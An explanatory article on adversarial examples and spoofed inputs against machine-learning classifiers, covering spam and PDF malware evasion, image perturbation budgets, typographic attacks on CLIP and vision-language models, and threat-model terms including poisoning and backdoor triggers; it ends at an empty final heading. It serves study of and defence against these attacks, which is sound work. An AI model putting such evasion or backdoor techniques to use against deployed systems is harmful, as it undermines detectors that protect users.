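# Adversarial Examples and Spoofed Inputs in Machine Learning Classifiers

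## How classifiers learn from correlations

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels, usually by scoring each label and choosing the highest. Spam filters, malware scanners and programs that sort photographs are classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within stated limits, so that a classifier mislabels it. A spoofed input carries the signal a classifier relies on without the thing that normally produces it. For example, a printed photograph shows a camera the pattern of a face when no person is there. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such inputs and the defences against them.

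These attacks work because of how people build classifiers. Nobody can write down rules that separate every photograph of a cat from every photograph of a dog, so engineers collect correctly labeled examples and use a training procedure to adjust the model until its answers match the labels. The model learns statistical associations between labels and features. A feature is any quantity that the classifier computes from the input and uses in its prediction.

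### From inputs to scores

A classifier takes a list of numbers as input. For a simple spam filter, the list has one entry for each word in a vocabulary, which is 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it does not. The list does not record word order, so a message and a scrambled copy of it produce the same input.

An image is a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255 for each pixel. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, or 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers per image, and ten labels, among them cat, frog, ship and truck. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. Most researchers use a part of it with 1,000 labels and about 1.3 million training images, which they commonly crop to 224×224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each. Programs usually divide every value by 255 first, so that it lies between 0 and 1.

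The spam filter gets its scores by counting. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, used the method known as naive Bayes, then the usual choice for spam. It treats each word as separate evidence and adds the evidence up:

log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over the words, of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

If "free" appears in 30% of the spam in the training set and 3% of the legitimate mail, the ratio is 10 and the word adds log 10, about 2.3, to the total. A word twenty times as common in legitimate mail subtracts about 3.0. The filter then compares the total with a threshold, which depends on how bad each mistake is. In one setting, Dalvi and colleagues gave the filter 1 point for every correct answer and deducted 1 for letting a spam through and 10 for discarding a legitimate message. With those values, the filter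 should discard a message only when the odds of spam exceed 5.5 to 1, a log-odds of about 1.7.

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass an image's pixel values through many layers of arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large network has millions of them. The last layer produces one score per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The weights are random before training, so the network's answers are random too.

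### Loss, gradient and clean accuracy

Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the network is. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the network gives a photograph of a frog a 90% probability of being a frog, the loss is about 0.1; at 1%, it is about 4.6. The gradient of the loss contains, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with new batches of images many thousands of times.

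The same calculus can be used to compute how the scores change as each pixel changes while the weights stay fixed. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, points out that this gradient gives the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so its gradient is the list of weights. An attacker who has the gradient knows which features to raise and which to lower.

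A network with enough weights can fit its training images perfectly and still fail on new ones, so engineers hold back a test set that isn't used in training. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits stored as greyscale images of 28×28 pixels, or 784 numbers each. The network made no errors on the training digits and mislabeled 1.64% of the test digits, a clean accuracy of 98.36%.

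That figure is a fair forecast of performance as long as future inputs come from the same source as the test set. Dalvi and colleagues objected that nearly all such methods assume that the process generating the data does not react to the classifier. This assumption fails for spam, because spammers do react to it. Paul Graham, a programmer who helped popularise statistical spam filters, made the same point in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, attributing part of the error to "a live human spammer working actively to defeat your filter."

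### Why any reliable signal will do

A word's weight in the spam filter depends only on two frequencies, not on what the word means or whether it has anything to do with the message being an unwanted advertisement. Dalvi and colleagues note that the filter uses words "independent of their actual meaning".

The Ling-Spam dataset shows how odd the learned associations can be. Its 2,412 legitimate messages all came from a mailing list for linguists, and its 481 spam messages were sent to the same list. A filter that counts words in this collection will treat the vocabulary of linguistics as evidence that a message is legitimate. In an invented example, a message's only telling words are "free", worth 2.3, and "cash", worth 3.7. Because spam is the rarer class in Ling-Spam, the filter adds −1.6, for a total of 4.4, well above the threshold of 1.7. (The sum leaves out the small contributions of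 absent words.) If the sender adds the word "syntax", worth −3.0, the total falls to 1.4 and the message goes through, even though the rest of the advertisement is unchanged.

A spam filter trained on mail from one mailing list can learn more than that list's quirks. Dalvi and colleagues trained a filter on Ling-Spam and tested it on a second collection, whose legitimate messages concerned conferences and jobs. It did only marginally worse than a filter trained on the second collection, so much of what it had learned carried over. But the test gives little evidence of how the filter would perform against a sender who deliberately chooses words it associates with legitimate mail.

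Suppose most of the ship photographs in an image classifier's training and test sets show blue water. Weights that connect blue in the lower half of the picture with the label "ship" then lower the loss, so training strengthens them just as it strengthens weights that respond to a hull. Clean accuracy rises as the classifier relies more on water. The training procedure does not distinguish features of the ship from features that merely appear with it.

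In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues trained classifiers to separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting the keywords that describe each file's internal structure. In the linear classifiers, the keyword with the largest weight was usually "/Linearized", which marks a file arranged for quick viewing over the web. This keyword is a good predictor because it occurs mainly in legitimate files, but it has no bearing on whether a file contains an exploit, and anyone can add it to a malicious one.

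Engineers could conceivably remove such features by hand from a detector that uses a hundred PDF keywords, though the detector would lose real predictive power. It is hard to see what removal would mean for a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, because no single pixel value is specific to a frog or to its background.

### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers who study how easily a classifier goes wrong need to state how much an attacker may change the input. If x is the original list of numbers and x′ is the altered one, the difference is r = x′ − x. Research on images mostly uses two measures of r. The ℓ∞ norm (read "L-infinity") is the largest absolute change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between x and x′, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

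The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change that the attacker may make under the chosen norm. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, which allows each colour value to move up or down by at most 8 steps on the original scale from 0 to 255. For example, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. Such a shift is hard to notice in most photographs, but the attacker may change every pixel at once and choose the direction separately for each colour value.

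The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank the same changes differently. If an attacker shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.031 and the ℓ2 norm is √3072 × 8/255, about 1.74. If the attacker instead changes one colour value in one pixel from 0 to 1, both norms equal 1. The single-value change is therefore smaller in ℓ2 but about 32 times larger in ℓ∞. The ℓ2 norm of a uniform shift also grows with image size, so shifting every value of a 224×224 photograph by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 12.2. A value of ε therefore means little unless the norm and dataset are also given.

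Neither norm measures how different two pictures look to a person. Moving a picture one pixel to the left changes many of its pixel values, some by a lot, but no viewer would care. For text and files, the natural budget is a count, such as the number of words a spammer adds to a message or keywords a malware author adds to a PDF.

### From spam filters to neural networks, 2004 to 2014

Attacks of this sort began with spam. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, described an early one at a conference at MIT in 2004. According to a BBC article excerpted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each time with a fixed number of random words added, and used the copies that got through to train an "evil" filter, which helped him find the best words to add. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006)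 reports that Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed in 2005 that adding random or common words without feedback on which messages got through was ineffective against a naive Bayes filter. A word equally common in spam and legitimate mail has a log ratio of zero, so adding it does not change the score.

Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spammer with complete knowledge of the filter. The spammer could add up to 20 words to a message, starting with those the filter treated as the strongest signs of legitimate mail. On the Ling-Spam dataset, the filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when they were unaltered and all 481 when the spammer added words. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

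They also built a filter that took the spammer's best strategy into account, and it missed only 93 of the padded spams. This is a best case for the defender, since the filter knew the attacker's costs and method. Over repeated rounds, the filter's performance swung between two levels. Words that the spammer used heavily became common in spam and stopped helping spam get past the filter, so the spammer dropped them, and they then became useful again.

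These attacks all targeted linear classifiers, including naive Bayes, and many researchers hoped that more complicated models would resist attacks better. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 study in which Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked a nonlinear PDF malware detector and succeeded with only 0.025% of the malicious files. Biggio and Roli argue that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too crude for a nonlinear one, so its failure was little evidence that the detector was secure.

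Biggio and colleagues then used the classifier's gradient to guide the attack. They tested it on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files and allowed the attacker only to add keywords, because deleting them tends to corrupt the file. Linear classifiers almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. Nonlinear classifiers resisted longer. Small neural networks at first looked much safer, because their score was nearly flat far from the boundary between the labels, so the gradient there gave the attacker almost no direction to follow. That protection largely disappeared once the attack also made each file more similar to known harmless ones. The collection was small, but two of the researchers, Šrndić and Laskov, later used the same attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

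Szegedy and colleagues reached similar results from another direction in a paper posted in December 2013. To understand what image networks had learned, they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. Biggio and Roli recount that the team expected to see large changes to the background or the objects, but the changes were almost invisible. For AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, the typical change per pixel value over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two steps out of 255. The team named such inputs "adversarial examples".

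Random noise of the same size as an adversarial change has almost no effect. On handwritten digits, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel, chosen to fool a particular network, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as strong left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still labeled about half of them correctly. The network tolerates random noise but fails along particular directions that such noise almost never follows, so its good test score gave no warning. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test input. They acknowledged that they did not deeply understand how often such inputs appear. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered another explanation, that the weakness comes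 from the largely linear way neural networks behave.

The attention these two papers drew has distorted accounts of the field's history. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, complain that several recent surveys date the field's beginning to 2014, which ignores a decade of earlier work on spam and malware. They are right, although they appear to count Biggio and Roli's survey among these, and Biggio and Roli reject that date on their first page. Biggio and Roli start the field in 2004, with Dalvi and colleagues, but they also mention an older result from outside machine learning proper, in which Matsumoto and colleagues misled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of plastic-like material.

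## Signals reproduced without their cause

Matsumoto and colleagues misled fingerprint readers that measure a pattern of ridges. In ordinary use, only the enrolled person's finger produces that pattern, so a match is good evidence that the person is there. A moulded copy of the finger is a spoofed input because it produces the same pattern while the person is somewhere else.

### Inferring a cause from its effect

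In many tasks the label causes the input. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give the example of a handwritten digit. A person intends to write a 7, so their hand moves and leaves an image. A classifier that labels the image "7" is predicting the cause from its effect, which they call anticausal prediction. Similarly, a face causes a camera image and a disease causes a shadow on a scan. In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) argue that most machine learning tasks are of this kind.

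Bayes' rule shows what the inference depends on. If Y is the cause and X is the signal, then

P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P(Y) / [P(X | Y) P(Y) + P(X | not Y) P(not Y)]

The product P(X | not Y)P(not Y) covers every way the signal X can arise without the cause Y. If other sources almost never produce X, this product is close to zero and X is nearly proof of Y. Someone who reproduces X with a mould, a printer or a loudspeaker raises P(X | not Y), so a classifier trained on earlier data will be too sure of Y.

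The conditional probability P(Y | X) describes how likely Y is when X is observed without interference, while P(Y | do(X)) describes how likely Y is when someone sets X from outside. If X has no influence on Y, then P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y), however strongly the two are correlated in the data. For example, drawing a shadow on a scan does not give the patient a disease. Schölkopf and colleagues use the example of storks and human births, which are correlated. The number of storks may help predict the birth rate, but standard learning theory assumes that new cases arise in the same way as the training data, so it does not cover what would happen if politicians brought in more storks.

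### A worked example

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay and 200 would default. On the day they apply, 560 of the repayers and only 20 of the defaulters have at least £2,000 in the bank. The lender notices that 96.6% of applicants with that balance (560 of 580) would repay, and decides to approve exactly those applicants.

Once the rule becomes public, half of the 420 applicants without the balance borrow £2,000 from a relative for a day. Of these 210 people, 120 repay the lender and 90 default. The lender now approves 790 people, of whom 680 (86.1%) repay, so the default rate among approved borrowers rises from 3.4% to 13.9%. The people who borrowed the balance repay at the same 57% rate as applicants without savings, because a one-day loan doesn't improve their finances. If every applicant without the balance borrowed it, the lender would approve all 1,000 and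 80% would repay. That rate is P(repay | do(balance)), and it is the same as if the lender approved everyone without checking balances.

If the lender had looked at credit card debt instead, applicants could have responded by paying it down, which frees up income. Suppose 60 of the 200 likely defaulters did so and became able to repay as a result. Then 860 of the 1,000 would repay, and the signal would have improved along with applicants' ability to repay.

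### Gaming and improvement

Strategic classification research studies people who know a decision rule and change their features to get a better result. Much of the earlier work treated every such change as manipulation. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes the classifier's prediction but not the true label, from improvement, which changes both.

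In their model, a person with features x chooses the change a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), the classifier's score after the change minus the cost of making it. A causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to whatever it directly influences, then determines what the change does to the true label Y. The improvement that a classifier f brings about is

I(f) = average of Y after everyone has responded to f − average of Y before

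Miller and colleagues count a classifier as an incentive to improve if I(f) is greater than zero, and as an incentive to game otherwise. In the loan example, with repayment as 1 and default as 0, the balance rule has I(f) = 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 and the debt rule has I(f) = 0.86 − 0.80 = 0.06. Because I(f) is an average, it can be positive even when most of the people who respond to the classifier are gaming it. If 60 applicants repaired their finances and 300 faked an improvement, I(f) would still be 0.06, and the lender would still have a fraud problem.

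Their main example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If skill leads engineers to contribute, an applicant who adds contributions to impress the company is no more skilled than before. If contributing builds skill, the same rule produces better engineers. The company's records could look the same in both cases, because observational data alone generally do not show which causes the other.

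A classifier that uses only effects of the label can still encourage real improvement instead of gaming, as an example from Miller and colleagues shows. Suppose X causes Y and Y causes Z, as hours of study lead to skill and skill leads to a test score, and the classifier uses only Z. The average improvement in Y is then −C₁₂, where C₁₂ is the part of the cost function that depends on changing X and Z together. If C₁₂ is −0.5, so that raising both takes less effort than raising the score alone, average skill rises by 0.5. Exams rely on something similar, because a mark is only an effect of knowledge, but most students find it easier to learn the material than to cheat.

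They also prove that any method guaranteed to find an improvement-inducing classifier when one exists could be used to find the direction of every arrow in a causal graph. To test whether A causes B, one makes B the label and sets the cost function so that people can change only A. If the method finds a classifier that raises B, the arrow runs from A to B, and if it reports failure, the arrow runs the other way. The proof assumes that some change to a cause always raises its effect on average, which holds for a broad family of graphs but not for all. The result implies that a designer who ignores causation is unlikely to find good incentives, even where they exist. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) studies the resulting learning problem, in which people's responses change both the features and the true outcomes.

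A spoofed input is a single case of gaming because it changes the prediction but not the truth. In the model, a signal remains trustworthy as long as producing it without its cause is harder than the result is worth, and a printed photograph is easy to make. "Gaming" is the system operator's word, but Miller and colleagues cite work arguing that the practice can be a legitimate way for people to exercise control over a system that judges them.

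### Shortcuts and chance shifts

A signal can also appear without its cause by accident. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, mention a network that may label a green, hilly landscape "a herd of grazing sheep" when there are no animals in it. They call the underlying decision rule a shortcut, meaning one that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically.

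"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when location no longer predicted the shape. At least three rules fit the training data, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location, and nothing in the data favours shape, the rule a person would choose. The paper also cites a pneumonia detector that did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

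Shortcuts and spoofing can occur separately, because a shortcut is a property of the classifier and spoofing is a property of the input. The sheep label involves a shortcut but no spoof. A face lock that uses exactly the proportions a person would use has no shortcut, yet a good photograph may still open it. Removing shortcuts from a classifier therefore doesn't protect it from spoofing. Both occur when someone deliberately exploits a shortcut, as when a malware author adds "/Linearized" to a PDF. Geirhos and colleagues think that adversarial examples are also at least partly a result of shortcut learning, a claim that depends on the nearly invisible patterns discussed in a later section.

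Chance shifts in the data differ from spoofing. Suppose a shadow appears on 90% of scans of people with a disease and on 5% of scans of people without it. At a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, a shadow means a 67% chance of disease. At a clinic where 1% have it, the same shadow means a 15% chance. A classifier trained at the first clinic will raise too many alarms at the second, but the 90% and 5% rates are the same at both, so the second clinic can correct the answer by putting its own disease rate into Bayes' rule. Spoofing changes how often the signal appears without its cause, P(X | not Y), and does so in response to the classifier. A corrected estimate may therefore not last, as Dalvi and colleagues found when their simulated spammer kept changing words.

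### Faces, voices and decoys

Biometric systems identify people by physical traits. In a presentation attack, the attacker presents the sensor with a copy of a trait, such as a printed face or a recorded voice. The attacker needs no access to the software.

A printed face does not obviously fit the definition, because the person's face did cause the image, by way of the photograph. "Without the cause" has to mean that the cause is absent at the time and place the label is about. If a program sorts holiday pictures by who appears in them, and one picture shows a framed portrait of Anna, "Anna" is a correct answer. A door lock that gives the same answer to the same portrait is wrong, because its label means that Anna is at the door. Whether an input is spoofed therefore depends on what the label is supposed to mean as well as on the input.

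Like a printed photo of a face, a replayed voice recording imitates a person who is not there. It reproduces the speaker's pitch and accent, often very closely. Detectors look for what the copying adds or loses, such as the flatness of paper or the distortion of a loudspeaker.

The maker of an inflatable decoy vehicle reproduces an outline typical of a whole class of vehicles and need not copy any particular one. A decoy usually carries only some of the signals of the real thing. One that looks right from the air but has no engine heat spoofs a classifier that uses ordinary photographs but not one that uses a thermal camera, unless the maker adds a heater. A human analyst could easily make the same mistake with the same photograph, so spoofing is not unique to machine learning.

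### The word "iPod" on an apple

CLIP, a model OpenAI introduced in 2021, was trained on images and their captions. It turns each image or piece of text into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar when the image and text belong together. To classify a picture, a user writes out the possible labels and chooses the one whose list is closest to the image's, without first training the model on those labels.

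Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to written words associated with it. One that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign. The researchers put handwritten labels on household objects to test whether the words alone could change CLIP's answer. CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod, and Gizmodo reported that CLIP was more confident in this answer than in its answer for the apple alone. The researchers called this method a typographic attack.

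The attack's success rate was measured on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A program wrote a word on each one, in the same font and at the same eight places. An attack succeeded if the intended wrong label became the most likely one, and pictures that already had that label did not count. CLIP labeled 74.2% of the pictures correctly before the text was added.

| Intended wrong label | Text added | Pixels changed | Success rate |
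|---|---|---|---|
| waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| piggy bank | three dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% |

When the word "pizza" appeared eight times on a photograph of a chihuahua, the model's probability for the correct breed fell from 17.5% to 1.5%, and "pizza" got 83.7%. Researchers found effective words by examining which units respond to text and by searching the short class names for ones that worked, so an arbitrary word would probably do worse. The words "meow" and "trash" also worked, although they are not label names, so a word only needs to be associated with the label.

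A written label can also raise a classifier's accuracy when it names the correct class. *Pixels still beat text* reports that CLIP scored 87.37% on CIFAR-10 without special training, and 100% when each picture carried a handwritten sticker naming its correct class.

The apple seems to fit the definition of a spoofed input only in part. In photographs on the web, the word "iPod" probably appears mostly with the device, on its box or in an advertisement, and the paper carries the word without the device. But unlike the printed face, the apple still gives its own true signal, which the classifier has to weigh against the word. The word is also really in the image, and "an apple with a note on it" would have been a fine caption, but the test allowed only single class names. That is a good reason not to claim that CLIP takes the apple for a music player, though it matters less to someone who uses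 CLIP as a classifier, since a classifier has to return one of its labels.

### Newer models

Many of today's vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, join an image encoder of the CLIP type to a large language model. *SCAM* (2025) tested both kinds on 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a Post-it note with an unrelated word written on it by hand. For comparison, its researchers painted over the words in a second copy of each picture. Every model had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would score 50%. Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average. Results for some individual models were:

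| Model | Word painted over | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The CLIP model chose the written word about two times out of three. Both LLaVA models use this CLIP model as their image encoder, so the larger language model in the 34B version seems to make up for much of the encoder's weakness. The 90B Llama model did worse than the 34B LLaVA, so size alone isn't enough. GPT-4o lost less than three points, so this simple form of the attack had nearly stopped working on one leading model by 2024.

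Misleading text in a picture still fools smaller models, especially when the attacker chooses the text to suit the question. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B, on questions about 600 attacked pictures from three collections. Average accuracy was 88.9% without the misleading text and 57.1% with it. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the text, or changing its font or contrast, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Deleting the text or replacing it with a vague word or meaningless characters raised it to 86.6%. The signal is therefore mostly the text's meaning, not its appearance. The paper's wider tests covered four models, the largest probably GPT-4.1 mini, so they don't show how the biggest models of 2026 would do.

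Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, traced CLIP's vulnerability to misleading text in images to particular attention heads in its image encoder, the components that pass information between parts of a picture. Without any retraining, weakening the heads that respond most to writing made CLIP better at classifying objects with the wrong written label. Switching these heads off also improved several vision-language models' answers about pictures with misleading text.

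Often, though, a model needs the text in a picture, as on a street sign or a price tag, and one that ignored all text would be useless there. *Read or Ignore* (2025) tests models with pairs of questions about the same scene, one that requires reading the text and one that requires ignoring it. Recent models and existing defences failed to do both well. Deciding for each question whether to use the text may be a partial solution. In *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026), an image encoder that accepts written instructions resisted misleading stickers better when told to ignore text.

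## What counts as an adversarial example

Anyone can see the paper label on the apple. Most research on adversarial examples concerns less obvious changes and relies on a definition that a program can mostly check. Take a classifier f, an input x with true label y, and a list of numbers δ (delta) to add to x. The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example if four conditions hold:

- f(x) = y: the classifier labels the original input correctly.
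- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: the change is within the perturbation budget under the chosen norm.
- f(x + δ) ≠ y: the classifier labels the altered input differently.
- The true label of x + δ is still y.

A program can compare the classifier's answers and measure δ, but it can't tell whether the true label has survived. Researchers usually choose a small ε and assume that it has. The standard measure of a classifier's weakness, robust error, rests on the same assumption:

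robust error = the average, over test inputs, of [1 if some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + δ) ≠ y, otherwise 0]

Here y is always the label of the original input, so if a change turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another, a classifier that outputs the new label still counts as wrong.

Other definitions are broader. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. That includes a printed face held up to a face-recognition door lock, where there is no original input to alter and no limit on the size of the alteration.

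### Who decides the true label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the source of true labels an oracle, a hypothetical function that gives the right label for every possible input, or a "garbage" mark for inputs that have no label. For pictures, the oracle stands for human judgement. For a PDF file, the true label depends on what the file does when opened, so a malicious file stays malicious as long as its exploit works.

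People reliably label ordinary pictures of digits. When Tramèr and colleagues showed 100 unmodified MNIST digits to 40 people, everyone gave the same answer for 98 of them, and over 90% agreed on the other two. Altered pictures are harder to label. The researchers accepted a new label for an altered picture only if at least 70% of viewers chose it, and some pictures had no label that met this threshold.

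### Why a norm ball, and must the change be invisible?

The set of inputs within distance ε of x is called a norm ball. Its main use, as Gilmer and colleagues explain, is to let researchers label altered images without looking at them. A test set has labels for a few thousand images, and researchers apply each image's label to every other image in the ball around it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced this setup as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, report that the best solutions mostly optimise the toy problem's measure directly and have not carried over.

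Because norms match human vision poorly, any choice of ε is problematic. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm was imperceptible. A classifier that ignores every change of that size will therefore miss the pineapple, while one that reacts to the pineapple may also react to meaningless changes of the same size.

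A better measure of distance would solve this, but it is very hard to find. If a distance always placed two pictures with the same label closer together than two with different labels, anyone could classify a new picture perfectly by comparing it with one labeled example of each class and choosing the nearest. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

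The formal definition doesn't require the change to be invisible. An invisible change guarantees the fourth condition, because x + δ and x must have the same label if nobody can tell them apart. Larger budgets don't guarantee this, and by 2018 many researchers were using perturbations that people could see.

### When a "3" becomes a "5"

Tramèr and colleagues turned an MNIST "3" into a "5" by changing 20 of its 784 pixels. People read the new image as a 5. Whether a classifier has failed on it depends on the definition:

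| Answer to the altered image | Judged by changed prediction | Judged against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| "3", as before | resisted the attack | wrong |
| "5" | fooled | right |

An invariance-based adversarial example is an altered input whose true label has changed although the classifier's answer has not. In the more familiar kind, called sensitivity-based, the answer changes and the true label does not. Suppose a classifier gives the same answer for every input within distance ε of x, and let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. If ε is larger than ε*, the classifier must be wrong on some input within that distance. If ε is smaller than ε*, changes larger than ε can still fool the classifier without changing the true label.

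To test real models, the researchers wrote a program that altered MNIST test digits. For each digit, it searched the training set for similar digits with a different label, rotated and shifted them slightly, and used the closest match as a guide for the changes. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Each of the 40 viewers then labeled 100 pictures, half of them unmodified. The table shows how often at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new label.

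| Alteration | New label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels, any size of change (program) | 55% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 (program) | 21% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 (by hand) | 26% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 (program) | 37% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 (by hand) | 88% |

The few-pixel attack changed about 26 pixels on average when it succeeded. In the ℓ∞ attacks, every pixel could change by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a very large budget. Even so, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 was a standard benchmark for MNIST, and many researchers considered robust classification of its digits close to solved.

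The robust models did worse than an ordinary network on the pictures that viewers now labeled differently. At a budget of 0.3, the ordinary network agreed with the viewers' new label 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 never agreed with it. These percentages are based on few images, since the program changed the viewers' label for only 21 of 100 digits at that budget. But the pattern held across several models and both kinds of change, and vulnerability rose steadily with the budget used in training.

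The clearest case is a 2019 defence with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the MNIST test digits, no ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4 could change its answer from the correct label. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within this budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the viewers only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with the viewers 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof is correct, but it covers the original labels, which people no longer give to many of the altered pictures.

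Such a model can still have good clean accuracy because MNIST's digits are all centred and tidied up, and few are ambiguous, so a crude feature can predict the label well. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4, but is probably a poor one in general. Tramèr and colleagues found that training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but models trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

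How far this applies beyond MNIST depends on the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labelers, and some defences have aimed at 32/255. The common budget of 8/255 is smaller and probably preserves the label of most images, but not all. This is one reason robust accuracy has an estimated ceiling of about 90% (see the section on adversarial training).

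### Threat models

A perturbation budget sets only one limit on an attacker. A threat model describes the attacker more fully, including what they want, what they know and what they can change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines standard terms for this in its report AI 100-2 E2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev et al., 2025).

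NIST's taxonomy divides attackers' goals into three groups: making the system unavailable, extracting private information from it, and making it give wrong answers, which NIST calls an integrity violation. Adversarial examples belong to the last group. The attacker may want a particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (an untargeted attack).

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its weights and any defence, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works, but can often submit inputs and see either its scores or only the label it chooses. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, since they use only the normal interface,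 and recommend white-box analysis to test the worst case.

NIST lists six capabilities: control of the training data, of the model, of the test inputs or of the source code, the ability to query the model, and a "label limit", meaning that the attacker can't change the labels of training examples. These capabilities help distinguish evasion attacks from poisoning attacks. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model, while in a poisoning attack the attacker interferes with training, for instance by inserting examples into the training set. A backdoor attack combines the two. The attacker plants training examples that contain a trigger, such as a small white square, and later adds the same trigger to an input to get the chosen answer. Adversarial examples are evasion attacks. The spam term "Bayesian poisoning" is misleading because padding a message with innocent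 words is evasion unless the filter later learns from that message.

The PDF attack by Biggio and colleagues is a good example of a complete threat model. The attacker wanted a malicious file to pass as harmless, knew the classifier's gradient, and could add keywords but not delete them. The file format imposed that limit. Limits on how much an attacker may change the pixels of a photograph usually have no similar technical basis.

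### Do real attackers follow these rules?

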